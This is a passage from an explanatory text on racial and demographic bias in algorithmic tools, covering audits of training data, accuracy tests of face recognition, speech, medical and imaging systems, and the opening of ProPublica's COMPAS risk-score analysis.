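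## Audits of training data: who is missing and who is counted too often

Researchers can check whether a tool's training data excludes or over-represents a group by counting the people in it, without running the tool. They need something to compare the counts with. If one in ten faces in a collection is dark-skinned, dark-skinned people are over-represented relative to Finland's population and badly under-represented relative to Senegal's. Police records have to be compared with actual offending, which is much harder to count.

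### Faces

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) examined two public collections of faces that researchers used as benchmarks, or standard tests for comparing systems. It classified people by the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to grade skin from type I, the lightest, to type VI, the darkest. The makers of IJB-A, which the US government released in 2015, had tried to make it geographically diverse, but 79.6% of its 500 people had lighter skin (types I to III) and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. In the other collection, Adience, 86.2% of 2,194 people had lighter skin. Buolamwini and Gebru used skin type instead of race because people who identify as Black vary widely in skin colour and racial categories differ between countries.

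A benchmark made up mostly of one racial group can hide errors on the others. Labeled Faces in the Wild, long a standard test for face recognition, was about 83.5% white by one estimate, and one system's score of 97.35% on it was not broken down by race. If all of that system's errors fell on the other 16.5%, its error rate for them would be roughly 2.65 / 16.5, or 16%. Nothing suggests that the errors were distributed this way, but the published score could not rule it out.

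Some of the skew comes from how people collect the photographs. Makers of large collections often use a face-detection program to select pictures, which excludes any face the program misses. Default camera settings also suit lighter skin, so photographs of dark-skinned people are more often badly exposed.

Darker faces are still scarce in widely used face collections. In *Skin Tone in the Wild*, Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to sort faces into the ten tones of the newer Monk scale and ran it on collections such as CelebA and VGGFace2. The five darkest tones had no significant presence in any of them, including those built to test fairness, and the lightest tone was scarce too. The count is rough, since on FACET, one of the fairness collections, the model matched the human labels only 27% of the time and came within one tone 70% of the time. The team's own annotators also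 often disagreed, choosing the same tone for 38.8% of faces, though they were within one tone of each other on 88%. The paper compares the collections with an ideal of 10% for each tone, which is a sensible target for a test set but doesn't describe any country's population.

Light skin tones can also be underrepresented. *AI-Face* (2024) describes a collection of mostly AI-generated faces in which the three lightest tones make up 0.97% of the total.

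### Skin disease

Software for detecting skin cancer learns from photographs of moles and other lesions, most of which have no record of the patient's skin type. In *Characteristics of publicly available skin cancer image datasets*, Wen, Khan and colleagues (2021) reviewed 21 open datasets with 106,950 images. Only 2,236 of the images (2.1%) came with a skin type. Among those, The Hospitalist reported, ten showed type V and one showed type VI, the two darkest types. The number of images showing dark skin among the other 98% is unknown, but 11 of the 14 datasets that gave a country came entirely from Europe, North America and Oceania, which suggests that dark skin was uncommon there too.

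The number of images has grown a great deal since then. *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026) covers 29 public datasets with 1,135,082 images, although these include skin diseases other than cancer. Labels for skin type remain rare. *Skin Type Diversity in Skin Lesion Datasets* (Alipour, Burke and Courtney, 2024) found them in only 3 of 54 datasets. One of the three, Fitzpatrick 17k, has 635 images of type VI, about 4% of those with a known type. Another, from Brazil, has one type VI image among 1,494.

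Alipour and colleagues list several reasons for the shortage, including unequal access to health care and poor-quality photographs. They also mention that skin cancer is less common in dark-skinned people. Even a dataset that matched the patient population might therefore contain too few dark-skinned patients for a model to learn from.

The shortage also makes its own effects hard to measure. A tester with a single image of type VI skin would get an accuracy of either 0% or 100%. *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) tests skin cancer detection for fairness, but its comparison by skin type on one dataset covers only types I and II, for lack of images of types IV to VI. *Exploring the Impact of Skin Color on Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2026) has a similar problem with HAM10000, a popular dataset in which most patients have type I or II skin. A study that finds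 no racial gap in such data may have had too few images of darker skin to detect one.

### Text from the web

Developers filter the web pages that language models learn from. The makers of C4, a widely used collection, removed every page that contained any word on a blocklist of "bad" words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined the removed pages, using a program trained on 60 million tweets and US census data to estimate each text's dialect. The blocklist had removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Many of the removed pages were harmless. In a sample, only 31% fell into groups of mostly sexual documents, and others dealt with medicine, science or law.

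More recent work often cites a range for how much African American English survives in training data. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) puts it at 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major datasets. The figures come from *Data Caricatures*, for which Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used the same program to identify the dialect in 12 open collections. The low figure is for RedPajama and the high one is for its successor, RedPajama-v2, which its makers filtered relatively little. The range leaves out FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages that Deas and colleagues treated as a baseline, where the share was 0.0009%.

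Most of the scarcity of African American English in C4 existed before filtering. According to Deas and colleagues' counts, C4 has about 281,000 documents in the dialect and would have about 447,000 without the blocklist. The blocklist therefore removed more than a third of them, but even the unfiltered version has only about one such document in every 900. Everyday conversation, where people use the dialect most naturally, rarely appears on the web as text.

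The dialect program is also unreliable. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers to check a sample of the C4 documents it had flagged. The speakers found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the texts to which the program gave a probability of 50% to 60%, but in only 23% of those to which it gave a probability above 90%. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The speakers thought that 51% of the C4 texts that did have such features were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker, and some came from companies' social media accounts. The true share of the dialect in C4 is therefore probably even lower than the published one, unless the program also missed many genuine texts. Neither figure measures the share of text by Black authors, who also write in mainstream English.

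Newer filters use models instead of word lists. Deas and colleagues found that 13 of the 16 filters they tested were more likely to discard African American English than mainstream white English. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that filters trained on Wikipedia and similar text tend to favour writing from wealthy, educated, urban areas. Training on Wikipedia alone does not explain the bias against the dialect, though, because two of the three filters that did not disfavour it were also trained on Wikipedia.

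*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) studied filters by gender and region of origin instead of race. Among sentences that mentioned Central Americans and had been flagged by at least one of four filters, a blocklist of sexual terms flagged 99.3%, while a model trained to detect abuse flagged 0.4%. These rates show how much the filters disagree, but not how much web text about Central Americans they remove. Two students judged a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters had flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the filters disagreed, so the figure for ordinary web text could be quite different.

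### Thin credit files

Lenders say that someone with one credit card and no loans has a thin file. In *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021), Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found that widely used American credit scores predicted default less precisely for minority and low-income borrowers. The main cause was thin files rather than a badly fitted formula, so adding race to the formula would have helped little.

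A noisy score can hurt people even if it is right on average. Suppose that 80 of 100 applicants would repay a loan, but their credit files are too short to tell them apart. A lender that requires an 85% chance of repayment will refuse all 100. With longer files, it might have identified most of the 80. In Blattner and Nelson's model of the US mortgage market, making scores equally precise for every group removed about half of the gap in approval rates.

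Fewer adults now lack a credit record. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, had estimated that 26 million had none in 2010. In 2025 it corrected that figure to about half as many and estimated that the number had fallen to about 7 million by 2020. Complete exclusion is therefore a smaller problem than it seemed, but a person's credit record can still be almost empty.

### Police records

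Kristian Lum and William Isaac's *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), the source of the Oakland figures that Ensign and colleagues used, compared police drug records with a separate estimate of drug use. Lum and Isaac built a synthetic population that matched Oakland's census figures, then used a 2011 national health survey to estimate how likely each person was to use illegal drugs. The estimated drug users lived all over the city, but the drug arrests that police recorded in 2010 were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, in largely non-white and low-income neighbourhoods.

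They then fed the police records to the published version of PredPol's algorithm and noted where it would have sent officers on each day of 2011. Most of its targets were in the neighbourhoods that already had the most arrests. Black residents would have been subject to this targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal in the two groups.

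The comparison is imperfect because the survey asked about drug use, while police also arrest people for selling drugs, which may be more concentrated than use. Some of the difference between the maps could therefore be real. The comparison was also a simulation. In a later trial in Los Angeles, Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler (2018) randomly alternated between patrol maps from an algorithm and maps from human analysts, and found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests. This is evidence against the idea that the algorithm made policing more unequal than it already was. It does not show that the police records are unbiased, since the analysts may have had the same blind spots.

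Gang databases are harder to check because there is no survey of gang membership to compare them with. New York City's Department of Investigation reported in 2023 that 99% of the people in the police department's gang database were Black or Latino. As in California, the percentage alone does not prove that police listed too many of them. Chicago's inspector general found stronger evidence in 2019. Officers there had labelled more than 15,000 people as gang members without naming a gang or giving a reason.

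### Missing from some data and watched through others

Indigenous peoples in Canada are undercounted in some data and overrepresented in other data. Statistics Canada could not fully count 63 reserves and settlements in the 2021 census. In the same census, Indigenous children were 7.7% of all children under 15 but 53.8% of those in foster care. Child welfare agencies therefore hold records on a large share of Indigenous families, and a risk model trained on those records would have extensive data on their contact with the state but little on the rest of their lives.

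Filling the gaps in the census could also increase surveillance. Many First Nations insist on principles called OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession), under which a First Nation decides who may collect information about its members, how they may use it and who keeps it. OCAP goes further than the proportional representation that Gentelet and Mathieu wanted. A community that controls its data can refuse to take part, and a developer would then have to accept an incomplete dataset or not build the tool.

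Buolamwini and Gebru pointed out that a group can be rare in benchmarks yet often targeted by the technology. At least 117 million Americans were in police face recognition networks, and an investigation across 100 police departments had found that African Americans were more likely than others to be stopped and subjected to a face search. Adding dark-skinned faces to the training data might prevent some false matches, but it would also make these searches more effective. Deas and colleagues likewise warn that gathering more African American English without its speakers' consent could threaten their privacy.

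### Bias as evidence

Ziosi, in *Rethinking algorithmic bias*, proposes using a tool's bias as evidence of inequality in society, and not just treating it as a fault for engineers to remove. If a credit model overestimates the risk of lending to a marginalised group, for example, the error may point to a history of discriminatory lending, and policymakers could respond by widening access to credit.

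It is hard to agree on what the evidence means. For *Evidence of What, for Whom?* (2024), Ziosi and Dasha Pruss interviewed 18 people from community organisations, universities and the public sector in the Chicago area about a crime prediction tool. Its own developers had reported that it exhibited "enforcement bias", or uneven policing of different neighbourhoods. Ziosi and Pruss found six ways of using this evidence. Some people wanted to distribute patrols more fairly, some wanted to abandon such tools, and others wanted to spend money on housing and schools. Still others thought the pattern justified existing police practice because, in their view, crime rates really did differ.

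Eighteen interviews cannot establish how common each view is, but they do show that people can interpret the same measured bias differently. An independent measure of crime, like the drug survey in Oakland, could support or weaken the claim that police were only following crime. It would not be enough to choose between better patrols and better housing, because that choice depends partly on values. Ziosi wants the people most affected by incarceration to have a central role in interpreting such evidence. This is a reasonable way to decide whose priorities should guide policy, though it would not settle the factual dispute about crime rates.

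### From skewed data to a skewed tool

Counting can show that a group is scarce in a dataset, or that the records disagree with another measure of the same conduct, but it can't show how either problem affects the finished tool. Dodge and colleagues found that a language model associated Jewish people with positive descriptions more often than it did Arab people. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally charged words in paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The model's bias matched the text, but the team acknowledged they had not shown that one caused the other. To show that, researchers would have to change the text, retrain the model and see whether its bias changed.

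A dialect's small share of the training documents does not always lead to worse service, either. When Haq and Saldías gave two language models instructions in African American English, the models refused less often than with standard English, and their answers were slightly closer to the reference text. Only the instructions were in dialect, and the researchers wrote them with a model's help, so ordinary users might get different results.

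A tool can also fail on a group for reasons largely unrelated to how many of its members are in the data. Skin disease datasets differ in the diseases they contain as well as in skin tone, so a model may do badly on a more diverse dataset because the diseases are unfamiliar. Kunwor (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, tries to separate these causes by using one dataset in which skin tone varies while the diagnoses stay broadly the same, and another that has many skin tones but mostly diseases absent from the cancer images. Lighting can also cause errors in face recognition. *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (2022) reports that systems mistook one person for another more often when both faces looked very dark or very bright in the photographs, because such images contain less detail. Adjusting the lighting when taking photographs could therefore reduce errors without adding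 faces to the training data.

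## Accuracy tests: where systems work worse for racialised groups

In an accuracy test, testers run a finished tool on cases whose correct answers they know, then count the errors for each group. This measures any gap in accuracy between groups but doesn't show what causes it. The testers don't need access to the training data, so they can test commercial systems whose makers keep that data secret.

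The results of accuracy tests on face systems depend on the task. Face analysis estimates something about the person in a photograph, such as their sex or age, without identifying them. Verification compares two photographs to decide whether they show the same person, as a phone does when it unlocks. Identification searches a database for one face, as police do with an image of a suspect. A system that often guesses people's sex wrongly may still be good at recognising them, so accuracy on one task isn't evidence of accuracy on another.

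### Guessing a person's sex

*Gender Shades* tested only face analysis, though people often cite it as proof that face recognition fails on Black people. Buolamwini and Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, then had commercial systems from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ classify each person as a man or a woman. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, after the companies had seen the results and updated their systems, and published the outcome as *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

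| Error rate | Lighter-skinned men, first audit | Darker-skinned women, first audit | Darker-skinned women, re-audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |

In the first audit, Face++ was wrong about only 0.7% of darker-skinned men, so dark skin alone did not cause its errors. The pattern persisted when Buolamwini and Gebru looked only at the South African pictures, which suggests that poor photographs from the African parliaments were not the only cause.

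The re-audit also covered Amazon and Kairos, two companies that the first audit left out. Their systems misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women, respectively, and none of the lighter-skinned men. This suggests that the other companies improved because the first audit named them, not just because the technology was improving generally. The re-audit used the same photographs as the first, though, so it can't show how far the improvement extended to other kinds of pictures.

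Gaps in face analysis have continued to shrink in at least one area, age estimation. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported falling disparities in the newest algorithms.

### Confirming an identity

A verification system gives each pair of photographs a similarity score, and its owner chooses a threshold above which the pair counts as a match. The system can make a false match, by accepting photographs of two different people as the same person, or a miss, by rejecting two photographs of the same person.

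In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published tests of nearly 200 face recognition algorithms on more than 18 million images of over 8 million people. Most were more accurate for some groups than for others. False match rates for Asian and African American faces were often 10 to 100 times those for white faces, while the rate of failing to match two photos of the same person varied much less. Some algorithms from Asian developers had no gap in false match rates between East Asian and white faces, which suggests the make-up of the training data matters.

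The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade body, replied that only four of 116 algorithms had a false match rate above 1% for any group in a test on police mugshots. The association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* gives the example of an algorithm that falsely matched 0.1% of pairs of Black women, which was ten times its rate for white men but still very low. The reply is reasonable for unlocking a phone, since a stranger would fail 999 times out of 1,000, but much weaker for searches. At those rates, comparing one Black woman's face with 180,000 photographs of other Black women would produce about 180 false matches, while the same search among white men would produce about 18.

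The gap in false matches still exists. In *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) presented NIST results for an algorithm whose threshold was meant to allow about one false match in 33,000 comparisons. When it compared men aged 20 to 35 from the same country, it falsely matched about 1 in 24,000 pairs from Poland and 1 in 1,550 from Ghana, a fifteenfold difference.

### Searching a database

A search compares one face with every photograph in the database, so even a tiny error rate can produce many false matches. If the chance of a false match in each comparison is *p* and the database holds *N* photographs of other people, a search returns *p* × *N* false matches on average. The chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* if the comparisons are independent. The table applies this formula to two imaginary groups, one with a false match rate ten times the other's.

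| Photographs in the database | Group A: false match in 1 of 1,000,000 comparisons | Group B: false match in 1 of 100,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 0.2% of searches | 1.8% of searches |
| 180,000 | 16% of searches | 83% of searches |
| 19,000,000 | nearly all searches | nearly all searches |

In the largest database, almost every search goes wrong for both groups, but a search for someone in group B returns about 190 wrong faces, compared with about 19 for someone in group A. The groups' search error rates can therefore be almost equal while group B remains much worse off.

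NIST's *FRTE Demographics* warns that this formula does not fit every search algorithm, because some do more than compare faces one by one. Direct tests are therefore necessary. In one test that Grother presented, the threshold was meant to give a false positive in 1 of 500 searches, but the rate for East Asian women was 1 in 16.

### How the threshold moves the gap

British police search the Police National Database, which holds more than 19 million custody photographs, with software from the company Cognitec. The UK's national measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory, tested that software in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It used photographs of 401 volunteers, most of them from agencies for actors and extras, to search a set of about 180,000 real custody photographs, divided equally between Asian, Black and white people and between women and men. In 3,914 of the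 searches, the set contained no photograph of the volunteer, so any face that scored above the threshold was a false positive. In another 3,513, the set did contain a photograph of the volunteer.

| Threshold | Searches that found the right person | False positives: white | False positives: Asian | False positives: Black | False positives: Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
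| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At 0.80, the false positive rate for Black volunteers was more than 100 times that for white volunteers. The exact ratio is unreliable because the white figure probably reflects a single false positive, but the difference is far too large to be chance. At 0.70, the ratio falls to about four, but the difference grows from 5 to 39 percentage points. Someone could therefore make the software look fairer by quoting the ratio at 0.70, or worse by quoting the one at 0.80.

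The threshold of 0.90 eliminates false positives for everyone, but the system then misses people in some groups more often than in others. The searches found 98% of the Asian volunteers who were in the database, 91% of the white ones and 87% of the Black ones. A strict threshold also gives the police fewer leads. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to use a system they knew to be biased after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

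In this kind of search, a false positive harms someone whose photograph is in the database and who may become a suspect. Most false matches come from the same group as the face in the search, so who is harmed depends partly on whom the police are looking for. The laboratory calculated that, at a threshold of 0.70, searching for each group in proportion to its share of arrests, rather than for every group equally, would raise White men's share of the top false matches from 4% to 29% and lower Black women's from 37% to 9%.

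The laboratory concluded that the choice of searches can affect the outcome more than the algorithm's bias does. But the algorithm's bias still has a large effect. In the laboratory's figures, white men account for about 69% of arrests but would get 29% of the false matches. Black women account for about 1% of arrests and would get 9% of the false matches, and Asian men account for 7% of arrests and would get 27% of the false matches.

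The real database is about a hundred times the size of the test database, so at any given threshold police should expect more false positives than the laboratory found. Its mix of people also differs from the equal mix in the test, which could make the gap between groups larger or smaller.

### Newer algorithms on the same faces

The Home Office has chosen an algorithm from Idemia for a new national face-matching service. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested it on the same photographs. At any threshold between 3,052 and 3,981 on Idemia's scale, the algorithm found every volunteer who was in the database and produced no false positives.

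The improvement included a smaller gap between groups as well as fewer errors overall. When the laboratory lowered Idemia's threshold until 2% of searches gave a false positive, the rate was 2.4% for Black volunteers and 1.5% for white ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The older Cognitec software had the hundredfold gap at a similar overall rate of 2.7%. This is the best evidence in these tests for the claim that racial gaps close as face recognition improves.

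Even so, a perfect score does not rule out errors. When *n* independent trials produce no errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. Roughly 590 of the searches that could have produced a false positive were of Black women, so the result is compatible with a false positive rate of 1 in 200 for them. The uncertainty is greater than this calculation suggests, because those searches involved only 60 women, each of whom appeared several times. A gap between groups also reappeared at very strict settings. With a threshold of 7,727, the algorithm found 97.4% of Asian volunteers, 95.2% of white volunteers and 92.5% of Black volunteers.

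Live face recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist, is a harder test because people are moving. In 2022, volunteers each walked about ten times past police cameras in London and Cardiff, among real crowds. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) ran those videos through a newer algorithm, using a watchlist of 180,000 photographs of other people.

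| Threshold | False alerts | Rate: white | Rate: Asian | Rate: Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 48 | 0.12% | 0.71% | 3.52% |
| 50 | 21 | 0% | 0.20% | 1.71% |
| 55 | 7 | 0% | 0.10% | 0.54% |
| 63 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Police watchlists are much smaller than this, and the laboratory assumed that the rate of false alerts falls in proportion to the size of the list. With 18,000 photographs on the list and a threshold of 55, it expected one false alert for every 5,700 passers-by who were not on the list. That would be six or seven false alerts in a crowd of 38,000, about the size of one of the London crowds, and usually none with a list of 1,800.

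The laboratory considered the algorithm equitable at a threshold of 55 because the differences between groups were not statistically significant, meaning that chance could explain them. But all seven alerts concerned just three people, a Black woman, a Black man and an Asian man, and the woman's walks appear to have produced five of them. That is too little evidence to show a gap or to rule one out. Under the laboratory's rule, using fewer volunteers would also make a verdict of "equitable" more likely, because differences would be less likely to reach significance. At a threshold of 50 the differences were significant. With a watchlist of 18,000, the expected rate for Black women was about 1 in 375, well above the limit of 1 in 1,000 suggested in British police guidance.

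In *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, Mansfield (2023) found a similar pattern when he tested NEC's NeoFace for the same laboratory. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition* reported that lowering the threshold to 0.58 or 0.56 produced more false positives, and that these affected more Black people than white or Asian people.

### Better software and better photographs

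An improved algorithm reduces errors only if it is installed. The UK's Police National Database used version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, although the company was already on version 5.9. In *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, a Cognitec manager told Biometric Update that upgrades since 5.5 had significantly reduced bias. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that in November 2026 police inspectors still found the algorithm more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities as suspects. Grother also lists the use of old algorithms as a risk.

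Better photography would mainly reduce misses, because a camera that underexposes dark skin or overexposes light skin loses the detail that the algorithm needs to recognise the same person twice. Exposure probably contributes to false matches too, since the 2022 work on lighting found more of them between very dark or very bright photographs. But NIST attributes false matches mainly to real similarity between faces, and finds differences in false match rates even among excellent photographs, so better lighting cannot remove the whole gap. An algorithm may give two strangers from one group higher similarity scores than two strangers from another, perhaps because it was trained on too few faces from the first group.

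Where and when a system is tested can affect its accuracy as much as who is being scanned. In the Corsight test, the algorithm's recognition rate for volunteers on the watchlist ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another in Piccadilly Circus. The rate varied much less between ethnic groups, from 88% for white volunteers to 91% for Asian and Black volunteers. More of the Black volunteers came on the Piccadilly day, which may have made the algorithm look better at recognising Black people than it is.

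### Speech

Courts, doctors and employers use software to transcribe speech, and a mistake in the transcript can affect a decision about the speaker. In *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* (2020), Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number the person said. The rate averaged 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. More than a fifth of the Black speakers' recordings had an error rate of at least 50%, compared with fewer than 2% of the white speakers'.

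The white speakers all came from California and the Black speakers from the eastern United States, so region may explain some of the difference. Vocabulary and grammar probably explain little of it, because the gap was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the systems had trouble with the sounds of African American English, most likely because they were trained on too few recordings of Black speakers.

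*Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English* (Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested four models from a later generation, which learn mostly from recordings without transcripts. All four did worse on African American English than on mainstream American English, and they made more errors when a speaker used more features of the dialect. Learning from much more audio had not removed the gap. The models and recordings differ from those in the 2020 test, so comparing the two studies can't show whether the gap had narrowed. Speech systems have also changed a great deal since 2024.

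### Medical devices and X-rays

A pulse oximeter shines light through a fingertip to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries. It usually involves no machine learning, but hospitals use its readings to decide who needs oxygen or a bed. Skin pigment absorbs some of the light, and a device calibrated mostly on light-skinned people can read too high on dark skin.

*Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Michael Sjoding and colleagues, 2020) used hospital patients' records to compare pulse oximeter readings with oxygen levels measured in arterial blood. Readings of 92% to 96% suggest that a patient is not in immediate danger. At the University of Michigan's hospital, the true level was below 88% for 11.7% of these readings in Black patients and 3.6% in white patients. In older records from 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

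Ashraf Fawzy and colleagues found a similar gap among COVID-19 patients in 2022. Oximeters missed a dangerously low oxygen level at least once in 28.5% of the Black patients and 17.2% of the white patients in the study. These studies include only patients whose doctors ordered a blood test, who are probably sicker than most, and they use recorded race as a rough guide to skin colour, so the rates may not apply to all patients.

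In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed that manufacturers test new oximeters on at least 150 people with a range of skin tones. Its previous guidance had accepted tests on ten people, two of them with dark skin. The proposal would not fix the devices that hospitals already own. A model trained on their readings will also learn the error, much as a crime model learns from uneven policing.

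In chest X-rays, the most worrying error is under-diagnosis, in which a model labels a sick patient healthy. In *Underdiagnosis Bias of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms Applied to Chest Radiographs in Under-served Patient Populations* (2021), Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained models on large public collections of X-rays and measured how often this error occurred in each group. The models missed disease more often in Black and Hispanic patients, women, young patients, and those on Medicaid, public insurance for people with low incomes. Rates were higher still for some people in more than one of these groups, such as Hispanic women.

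Mélanie Bernhardt, Charles Jones and Ben Glocker objected in 2022 that the data alone could produce such a pattern. Software had extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports, and it may have made more mistakes for some groups than for others. Disease rates also differed between the groups, which can lead to different error rates when the same threshold is used for everyone. The objection is serious because, as with police records, the same flawed labels serve as the correct answers in the test. The true gap could therefore be smaller or larger than the measured one.

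The problem persists in newer models. *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a model trained on X-rays paired with their reports. The model could rival radiologists in overall accuracy, but it under-diagnosed marginalised groups more than they did, and Black women most of all.

### From the laboratory to the street

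The laboratory's photographs for the British searches were sharper than many that police use. Photographers retook pictures that were out of focus, and the faces measured about 200 pixels from eye to eye. The inspectors found that in real cases police had uploaded images that were blurred or showed several faces. Stored photographs can also be poor. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reported that a "sizeable portion" of Scottish custody images from 2019 to 2024 were unusable for face recognition. Grother warns that very low resolution can make an algorithm give high similarity scores to photographs of different people. A threshold that eliminated errors in the laboratory may therefore allow some in practice, so the Home Office promises in its *Summary* (2025) to monitor the Idemia system in use.

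The tests also leave out the officers who look at the results. An officer may reject a false match or believe it too readily, and the inspectors met investigators who did not know that a match was only a lead. At least nine wrongful arrests in the United States had followed false matches by March 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

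Records from the field have the opposite weakness, because nobody knows the right answers. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, described a trial in which police scanned more than 500,000 faces at London railway stations and had one false match. That is a very low rate, but one error is too few to show a gap between groups. The police also can't know how many people on the watchlist walked past unrecognised. *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, notes that Essex Police paused its live face recognition after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias.

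No test of an algorithm can show whom officers will choose to scan. In South Wales, officers can photograph someone with a phone and check the face against police databases. People from ethnic minorities made up 24% of those scanned in 2025, compared with about 7% of the population and 11% of people arrested, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026). There were only 271 scans, and most followed a suspicion of crime or a breach of bail. But if officers kept choosing people in those proportions, about a quarter of false matches would still be of people from ethnic minorities, even if the algorithm had identical error rates for every group.

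## Court records: risk scores and two conflicting measures of fairness

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) estimates how likely a defendant is to offend again. Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, developed it. Testers can check a face match immediately, but they must wait to check a prediction about someone's behaviour. Court records eventually make that check possible, and they have made COMPAS one of the most closely studied tools in the argument over racial bias.

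COMPAS gives defendants separate scores from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending, violence and failing to appear in court. A score of 1 to 4 means low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The questionnaire has 137 questions, answered by defendants or from criminal records, according to the American news organisation ProPublica. The company Northpointe says in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of these questions concern a defendant's needs and play no part in the risk score. Race is not an input, though education and employment are. Northpointe keeps the exact calculation secret.

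Courts use the scores at several stages. In Fort Lauderdale, Florida, they help set defendants' bond amounts, and by 2016 judges in nine states received COMPAS or similar assessments at sentencing. The judge makes the decision and may disregard the score.

### ProPublica's study of Broward County

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) compared two people arrested for petty theft in the Fort Lauderdale area. Brisha Borden, an 18-year-old Black woman, and a friend had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter and then dropped them. Borden had a record of juvenile misdemeanours, and COMPAS gave her a risk score of 8. Vernon Prater, a 41-year-old white man with convictions for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, had shoplifted tools worth $86.35 and got a 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, while Prater was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse.

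The pair is a vivid example, but comparing them cannot isolate the effect of race because Borden was also 23 years younger. In ProPublica's analysis, youth was the strongest predictor of a higher score. Defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged ones to get a medium or high score, even with the same criminal record.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* contains the statistical evidence. Its reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had scored in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 scored before trial and matched them to later criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing. In a random check of 400 cases, 3.75% had been matched to the wrong records.

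The main comparison covered 7,214 defendants, and a medium or high score counted as a prediction of reoffending. The table gives the results for Black and white defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Rearrested within two years | 1,901 | 966 |
| Medium or high score | 2,174 | 854 |
| Medium or high score, and rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
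| Medium or high score, but not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
| **Base rate** (rearrested) | 51% | 39% |
| **Selection rate** (low score) | 41% | 65% |
| **Predictive value** | 63% | 59% |
| **False positive rate** | 45% | 23% |
| **False negative rate** | 28% | 48% |

Among defendants with no later arrest, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received a medium or high score. Among those with a later arrest, white defendants were much more likely to have received a low score. When ProPublica compared people of the same age and sex with similar charges, prior records and later conduct, Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a medium or high score.

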